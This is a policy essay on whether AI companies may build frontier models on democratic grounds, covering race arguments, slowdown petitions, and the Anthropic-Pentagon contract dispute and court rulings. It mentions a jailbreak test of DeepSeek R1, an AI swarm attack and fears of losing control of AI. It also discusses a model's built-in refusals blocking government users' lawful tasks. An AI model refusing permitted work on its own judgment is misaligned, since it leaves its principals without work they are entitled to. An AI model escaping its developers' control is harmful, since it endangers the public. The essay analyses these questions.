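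Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take less care over safety. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. These figures are old for this field, but Anthropic says an independent test in 2026 showed the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

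Whether an authoritarian lead would be *far* worse depends partly on what democracies do with theirs. Four of the six surveillance and policing systems that Sania and colleagues compared came from countries with competitive elections. In his June essay, Amodei warns that a government could use a drone army to entrench its own power, because machines might obey unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse. He wants a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and a law to stop officials from buying Americans' private data in bulk. If democracies need new laws to lead safely, the argument that they should lead also supports passing those laws.

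Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's treatment of China. Amodei warns in his general writing about AI that people could lose control of it, but when he writes about China, he seems to treat the same systems as tools under the state's control. A full comparison would have to include a future in which no government controls the most powerful AI, where it may not matter much which country built it.

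Amodei answers, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". After the Hugging Face attack, that description is too favorable to American companies. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese developers may well be more careless, but haste could also lead an American company to lose control of its systems.

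### Whether staying ahead requires speed

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how to persuade them to stop. If he was right, a long halt in the democracies alone would eventually give authoritarian countries the lead.

Even if democracies must lead in AI, it doesn't follow that companies must go as fast as they can. Testifying for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Governments control that access, and the more the lead depends on chips, the less it depends on how quickly Anthropic or OpenAI releases its next model.

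A rough calculation shows how long American developers could slow down before losing a lead. If they are 18 months ahead and slow to half the Chinese pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes in three years. A six-month lead would last one year. The calculation assumes that Chinese progress continues at the same rate whatever the Americans do. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says, they would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy.

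Anthropic also argues for a large lead because, in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. On this view, a lead is valuable because it lets people be careful, but a company never gets that benefit if it always uses its lead to go faster.

Some critics think that talk of a race creates much of the danger. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, warned that such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence. Chinese companies are plainly trying to reach the frontier now, whatever their leaders intend, so his doubts are no longer a good reason to ignore them.

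An overwhelming American lead in AI could provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter, depending on how Beijing sees it. Bauschard cites a warning in a 2025 FP Analytics report that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raise a safety objection that applies even if the AI arms race is real. Engineers who build nuclear and defence systems have to meet risk limits that society has come to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have used the supposed arms race to press for looser limits of their own choosing, and that unreliable military AI would make the country less secure. They think a democratic process should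 decide how much danger to human life is acceptable.

The premise also assumes that private companies must do the work. A government could run the project itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, or hire companies to build to its specifications. The companies can reply that they already have the staff, the money and the experience. That is a good practical reason to involve them, but it would equally support hiring them as contractors under close government direction.

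### What the argument leaves open

Even if all these doubts have good answers and a democracy must lead, it still isn't clear which company may build what, how much risk it may take, or who should decide.

Several American companies work at or near the frontier. If Anthropic cancelled its next model, OpenAI and Google would probably keep the United States ahead, and Anthropic and Google could do the same if OpenAI dropped out. The country may need some of these companies, but no single company can easily show that democratic leadership depends on its next model. Even if the country needs such companies, it still has to choose which ones act on its behalf, and a company has not been chosen just because it has built a capable model and offered to help.

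The argument also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. One company might release a model only if it put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, while another might accept a chance of one in a hundred. Both would be helping a democracy to lead. The people exposed to the second company's risk would include its competitors' customers, people who never use AI, and everyone in countries with no influence over American policy.

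The argument that democracies must lead in AI rests largely on their citizens' ability to restrain the people in power. If a company alone decides what to build and how much danger is tolerable, citizens cannot restrain the people making the decisions that matter most. Advocates who care about democratic control should therefore want the public or its representatives to make those decisions, or at least be able to overrule them.

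### Acting in an emergency

A company could reply that the danger is too urgent to wait for public authorisation. In an emergency, people may rightly act without it.

The well-known American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) shows how this works. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a storm so violent that the ship could not safely leave. The crew kept it tied up and replaced the ropes as they broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing about $500 in damage. Minnesota's supreme court held that the crew had acted prudently, but that the ship's owner must pay for the damage.

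The dock's owners had not given the crew permission to damage the dock to save the ship. The storm justified what the crew did, but only while it lasted and only as far as the ship's safety required. It did not entitle the captain to stay all winter or to tell other ships where to moor.

A frontier developer might claim a similar justification if it had to act before anyone could give permission. Amodei makes the best case for this in his June essay. He writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". But Altman was making the leadership argument in public in 2024, and since then companies have testified to Congress, lobbied for export controls and helped to pass state laws. They have also had time to ask for permission, even if Congress has been slow to answer.

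Ding accuses Anthropic of using a state of emergency for its own purposes. He notes that Amodei once expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the company's paper gives 2028. The forecast looks more plausible after the summer of 2026 than it did when Ding wrote. Even so, a short deadline gives a legislature reason to hurry but doesn't transfer its power to a company.

Frontier developers also differ from the crew of the *Reynolds*, who did not make the storm worse by staying at the dock. The developers add to the danger they cite whenever their competition pushes everyone to move faster.

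The court also made the owner of the *Reynolds* pay, even though the crew had taken reasonable care. Amodei argues in his November essay that AI companies should be liable for damage caused by their own carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His standard is the usual one for accidents, but a company that invokes an emergency to justify putting strangers at risk has a weaker claim to be judged by it.

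### How fast to go

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were not asking for a slowdown now. The statement asks the government to support an international effort on "technical and governance tools", because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

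Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. A company in this position may race even though it thinks the race is a mistake.

The petition is good evidence that the leadership argument does not settle how fast companies should develop AI. The signatories build these systems, and many work for companies that tell governments democracies must lead. They did not reject that goal, but they wanted a way to slow development. Because they were self-selected, their number does not show what most employees think. They have no more authority from the public than their employers do, and they sensibly asked a government for help.

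Pressure on the companies to slow development grew in September. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on them to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

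Days later, Amodei (2026) himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that this development could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

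Amodei kept the leadership argument. According to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Others who share his worry about China recommend very different speeds. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, cites that worry to oppose the slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with Beijing. He would resume development only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

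Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is and whether China would agree to a deal, questions that have little to do with whether democracies should lead.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It also called for legislation to limit how quickly companies could use new models to improve the next ones. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by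 at least six weeks. Both delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but Anthropic chose their lengths and can change them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them. Evaluators whom a company invites in may hope for a job there, especially if its staff earn several times as much as they do. Amodei had called on governments to make other frontier developers admit evaluators too, which would meet part of this objection if a legislature agreed.

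Companies may need the government's permission to slow down together. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and require government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. About two weeks later, President Trump and the companies signed the White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

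## What a defence contract authorises

A defence contract legally binds both sides, whereas the White House accord was only "morally binding". The officials who sign it have the power to spend public money and answer to an elected president. If any of the companies' dealings with the government gives them public authorisation, a defence contract seems the most likely to do so.

### How the Pentagon buys AI

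Congress writes the purchasing laws and approves the money. The president appoints the secretary of defense, and offices in the secretary's department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) choose suppliers and sign agreements. In 2025 the office that bought frontier AI was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

Officials can buy AI by several legal routes, which Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, describes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Most federal AI purchases follow the rules for commercial products in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Under these rules, an agency starts from the seller's standard terms, including limits on use, much as any other customer would. Agencies can also add AI features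 to a software licence they already hold, or order on terms that the General Services Administration has negotiated for all agencies. The rulebook also lets officials negotiate a contract from scratch, with their own terms on data and transparency, but they tend to avoid this for AI because it is slow.

An other transaction agreement is a contract for research, prototypes and some production that falls outside the standard procurement rules. The defence department used these agreements for its 2025 awards to frontier AI developers. Because the standard clauses do not apply, the two sides negotiate the terms, which can include limits on how the military uses a company's model. Officials can also insist that the contract contain no such limits.

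The usual dispute procedure does not apply either. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to the government's actions must normally keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this act does not cover other transaction agreements, so the parties must write their own dispute procedure if they want one. More than one contract may also govern Claude's use. Claude reaches the military's classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, so some of the terms may be in a commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic.

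The public sees little of this. The Pentagon announced the recipients, maximum values and general purpose of the 2025 awards. OpenAI later published several paragraphs of a separate agreement for classified work, but not the full text or the type of contract. Tillipman argues that without both, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement's limits are enforceable.

Members of Congress do not vote on the terms of individual agreements. They hear more when the department excludes a supplier as a security risk, because the law then requires it to notify the relevant committees and explain the risk and its reasons. But when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic in March 2026, his letters to the committees did not describe any milder measures the department had considered.

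Tillipman uses the term "regulation by contract" to describe how the rules for military AI increasingly come from private agreements with individual suppliers. These agreements bind only the parties, who can rewrite them. She thinks this is a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons because contracts, unlike statutes, are not publicly debated.

### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The government can spend much less than the ceiling. The stated purpose was to speed up the Defense Department's adoption of advanced AI. According to GovCon Wire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*, the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The office also hoped the companies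 would learn more about national security needs.

The companies mostly announced the awards as suppliers would. Anthropic's head of public sector said the award "opens a new chapter in Anthropic's commitment to supporting U.S. national security". Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, wrote of "advancing the deployment of innovative technology across the defense ecosystem". Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI, when announcing its award, also said its products were available to purchase.

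None of these statements presents the award as approval of the company's wider plans. The companies' language became grander in February 2026, when Anthropic's work with the Pentagon was in doubt and OpenAI was negotiating its own deal. In a statement published by Anthropic (2026), Amodei wrote of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He listed Anthropic's services to the government, including being the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified networks. Two days later, OpenAI wrote "We believe strongly in democracy" in introducing its own agreement.

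### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was a well-established supplier with a top-secret facility clearance, which the department had granted after 18 months of vetting. Claude had the highest level of cloud security approval for unclassified work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials had not treated either prohibition as a security risk.

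That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused on two points:

- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.
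- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do this reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the department's request a general policy. In his AI strategy memo, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Tillipman reports that he also directed them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads the second order as covering the safeguards that developers build into their models as well as the wording of contracts.

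Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

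Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company, including for work unrelated to the military.

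On 2 March, Hegseth's under secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language, with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the two posts. Altman later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The company said it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

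The published terms let the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Most of the limits that follow refer to existing rules. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limits on private information refer to the Fourth Amendment, intelligence statutes and the department's own directives.

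On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance. Under the new terms, officials may not "intentionally" use the system for surveillance of Americans at home, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Tillipman attributes the changes to a public backlash, including a letter from AI workers and a user boycott, rather than to any legal review.

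The March language appears to forbid an officer from using the model to follow named Americans through location data bought from a broker. But if the officer is mapping a foreign network and the model produces a list of Americans who have been in touch with it, it is unclear whether this counts as "intentional" surveillance. The published terms do not define domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition, since compliance may depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what the model produces.

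An official at the department would be the first to decide what the contract allows. Anthropic had wanted its own prohibitions to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI accepted similar limits but defined them by reference to law and policy, which the government interprets. Tillipman thinks this is why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits and reject Anthropic's. If OpenAI disagreed with an official's reading, it could argue that the government had broken the contract, but any ruling would probably come months or years after the surveillance.

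OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published language and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. Tillipman is less certain. The contract cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which partly supports OpenAI's reading, but the clause that would settle the matter may be in the unpublished part. If OpenAI is wrong, the department could weaken the limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its own policy.

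OpenAI's technical controls may protect people better than its contract. The company runs the model only on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. Unlike a lawsuit, a filter can stop a forbidden request before it does harm. But if the filter blocks something lawful, nobody outside the deal knows whether the department can insist that OpenAI remove it. Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to a private company constraining the military, then signed a deal that seems to give OpenAI considerable control over how its system works in practice. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government working with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was relying on the government's patience at least as much as on a contractual right.

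OpenAI could also terminate the contract if the government broke it, but only after the forbidden use had happened. Ending the contract might be difficult too. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

### The courts disagree

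Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had acted under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows the secretary to exclude suppliers from national security systems. According to Lawfare, Congress enacted it after a foreign intelligence service got malware into classified networks on a USB drive. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it.

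Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court nonetheless accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In the reasoning quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

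In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one in its final decision on 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
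| Whose conduct can create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

The two statutes are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, held that a company can be a risk under the 2018 act because of what it does, even without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that he took "manipulate" to mean only operating or controlling something skilfully. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors"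 who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department finds unreasonable.

The judges also differed on the facts. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix one such problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. Katsas also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about that use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product, but somewhat better evidence that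 a commander could not be sure in advance what Claude would do, which was enough under Katsas's reading of the act.

Both courts accepted that the department can choose its suppliers. Lin described it as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The majority in Washington held that the First Amendment does not force the government to continue a contract it regards as dangerous (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Tech Policy Press had called the affair a procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. On that view, the department could have bought from someone else.

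On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, and the September ruling stands in the meantime.

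### A purchase authorises a use

Throughout the litigation, the parties argued about how the military could use Claude and whether Anthropic could limit that use. OpenAI's published terms also cover how officials may use a model, permitting lawful purposes and ruling out certain uses. They do not address whether OpenAI should train a more capable successor, how dangerous that model may be or when the public should get it.

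Suppose a navy orders diesel engines from a manufacturer. The order entitles the navy to run the engines and the manufacturer to be paid for them. If the manufacturer then wants to build a larger foundry beside a town, it can't use the navy's order in place of planning permission. The navy may badly want the engines and even hope the foundry goes ahead, but it did not decide whether the town should live with the smoke.

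The 2025 awards are a slightly harder case because they paid for development as well as use. Anthropic agreed to prototype "frontier AI capabilities" for the department, so officials authorised some new work. That permission covers the prototypes but not the general-purpose models that Anthropic trains on its own account and sells to other customers.

Anthropic was as free to build frontier models after losing its Pentagon contract as it had been before, so the contract was not what gave it permission to build them. Neither Trump nor Hegseth told the company to stop training models. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, it announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for computer security. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began using the model.

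### Whether buying is a public judgement

A defender of the companies could object that weapons and intelligence systems are not ordinary purchases. Soldiers' lives depend on them, and the officials who buy them examine them closely, spend money that Congress has approved, and answer to a president whom the public can remove. If these officials conclude that the country needs frontier AI, their decision may be the closest thing to a considered public judgement that anyone will get.

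Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the defence department and outside cloud providers test it on realistic tasks without Anthropic's supervision. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that only officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights its wars. The institute made this argument against Anthropic, but the argument also gives the purchase some democratic weight, because accountable officials who decide that a model would help to defend the country are doing the job the public gave them.

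But the officials were judging whether a product was secure and useful enough for the military. A tester who checks how Claude summarises intelligence reports has not considered whether companies should race to build something much more powerful, or how the race might harm people who never use Claude. The purchases were not always very deliberate, either. OpenAI and the department negotiated their agreement in a few days and were rewriting it by the following Monday. Hegseth asserted in his January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This judgement about AI risk by a senior official is probably the best evidence for the defender's case, but the memo was an instruction to his department about its own use of AI.

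The defence department gave Anthropic an award in July 2025 and declared it a threat in March 2026. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. If the award showed public approval, the threat designation would have to show public disapproval, and American public opinion is unlikely to have reversed twice within ten months. More plausibly, officials made several decisions about a supplier, for reasons that had little to do with whether the public wanted frontier AI.

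A defender could reply that the designation was a bad decision and should not count. Lin's findings would support this, since the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. But by that standard, someone must examine how officials reached a decision before calling it a considered public judgement. The awards and OpenAI's agreement would need the same examination, and outsiders have seen too little of them to do it.

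### Support that one official can withdraw

In August 2025 the General Services Administration had agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government. On the day of Trump's post it announced that it "stands with the President" and suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". By the end of the following week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access. As far as their announcements and messages show, the agencies followed an instruction and did not reassess Claude for themselves.

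Government support still has value, and the power to withdraw it is often good. A writer in Lawfare asks whether a future president should be able to drop xAI if the company refused to support processing asylum claims or enforcing civil rights. Most critics of the Anthropic decision would probably say yes. A government that could never drop a supplier would give that supplier some power over public policy.

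Still, support that depends on one official's goodwill is a weak basis for claiming public authority. If Congress had passed a law authorising a company to develop a certain class of model within stated limits, the president could not have cancelled the authorisation with a post. Congress would have had to repeal or amend the law in public. Anthropic instead had a supplier's protections, which are uncertain enough that two federal courts disagreed about them.

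The threat of exclusion also makes it harder to tell what a contract means. Tillipman expects companies to accept whatever terms the government demands if hard bargaining can get them designated a supply-chain risk, and Henderson's dissent suggests that the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this more likely. A company that keeps its contract under those conditions has shown that it will accept the department's terms, but not that it has persuaded the department, let alone the public, that its plans for AI are sound.

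## The argument that companies should defer to elected government

Altman defended OpenAI's Pentagon contract on democratic grounds. He took questions about it on X on 28 February, the day after the two sides reached the agreement, and Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduced many of his answers. He did not think "unelected leaders of private companies" should have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would turn off its model if officials broke the agreed rules. But he wrote "We trust their authority" and said the company would not turn it off merely because it disagreed with a lawful military decision.

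Altman applied this argument even to US military spying on foreigners, which he accepted but disliked. He worried that surveillance could make AI less "democratized", and said democratization might be the principle he cared about most. But he added, "I don't think this is up to me to decide," according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. He was blunter with his staff on 3 March, telling them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026) reports that he said an employee might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

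At an investor conference two days later, Altman said that elected officials, rather than technology executives, should ultimately decide how far AI goes in national defence, according to a Wall Street Journal report that AlterNet's *'Opportunistic and sloppy'* quotes. He acknowledged that the democratic process was messy and had deep flaws.

Put in order, his reasoning is the deference argument:

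1. Nobody elected the leaders of AI companies.
2. Voters elected the country's political leaders, who therefore hold democratic authority.
3. People with democratic authority should decide the most important ethical questions about AI.
4. So companies should leave those questions to the elected government.

Unlike the leadership argument, which is a reason for companies to hurry, this argument requires them to give up deciding the hard questions themselves. But a company can also benefit from deferring. If its executives really do leave those questions to elected leaders, they can say that its military work rests on those leaders' authority and not on their own.

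### The case for deference

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks both sides of the Anthropic dispute had a point. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He objects to "private companies unilaterally constraining the government through product design". This is a serious worry about AI in particular, because if many agencies come to rely on a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests, the developer's opinions start to work like a law on what the state may do, except that voters can't repeal it and officials may not discover it until the model refuses a request.

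Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence contractor Anduril, argued that even a harmless-looking contract condition gives the supplier power over policy. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who disagrees with him, explains the reasoning using the example of a contract that forbids the military to target innocent civilians. Somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and if the supplier enforces the clause, its executives help to decide.

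The problem is worse when decisions are urgent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei replied that officials could call the company. That is one side's account of a private meeting, but a commander with a few minutes to act clearly can't wait for a supplier to interpret its own terms. Emil Michael, who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, told Pirate Wires that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning missile strikes. Anthropic later dropped most of its restrictions, so his complaint fits the original terms better than the two restrictions that remained in February.

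Nathan Leamer, who runs a campaign group called Build American AI, compared AI companies with Ford in The Washington Times (2026). Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers in the Second World War without asking to see the target lists, because civilian leaders chose the strategy and industry supplied the tools. The comparison works well for the choice of missions but less well for general-purpose AI, because Ford knew what a bomber was for. Claude can plan an air raid, summarise foreign intelligence or compile files on a million citizens, so a company that sells it without conditions agrees to far more than Ford did.

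### Anthropic's answer

Amodei accepted much of the argument. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he said the company's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. On this view, the military decides whether to strike a convoy, but a supplier can refuse in advance to sell its product for certain kinds of work.

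The two exceptions rest on different grounds. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because of their reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the department improve them. Engineers often make such judgements, and Castro (2026) points out in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that aerospace and cybersecurity contractors routinely attach safety standards and operating limits to what they sell.

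Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was political. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Amodei concluded that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. He may well be right, but this is an opinion about what the law should be, so the argument for deferring to elected government applies more strongly to it than to a warning about faulty equipment. Rozenshtein notes that AI analysis of public information might be exactly what intelligence agencies need to find real threats.

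The problem Luckey raised also applies to usage areas, because some requests are borderline. If an analyst asks Claude for a list of everyone who visited a foreign consulate last year, somebody must decide whether this is counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports, or mass surveillance, which it forbids. Anthropic's distinction reduces the number of such decisions but does not eliminate them.

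### Which government?

Altman's statements refer at different times to the elected government, the defence department, the democratic process and the Constitution. A company can usually respect all four, but sometimes it has to choose between them.

Voters elected President Trump, but not Hegseth or Michael. Those officials get their authority from the president and from laws that Congress passed, and it extends only as far as those laws allow. Voters also elected Congress, where, as Amodei notes, members of both parties have opposed the purchase of Americans' data. If a defence official wants AI to analyse that data, a company that helps is siding with one branch of elected government against many members of another. Until Congress turns that opposition into law, the official still has the better claim to the company's deference.

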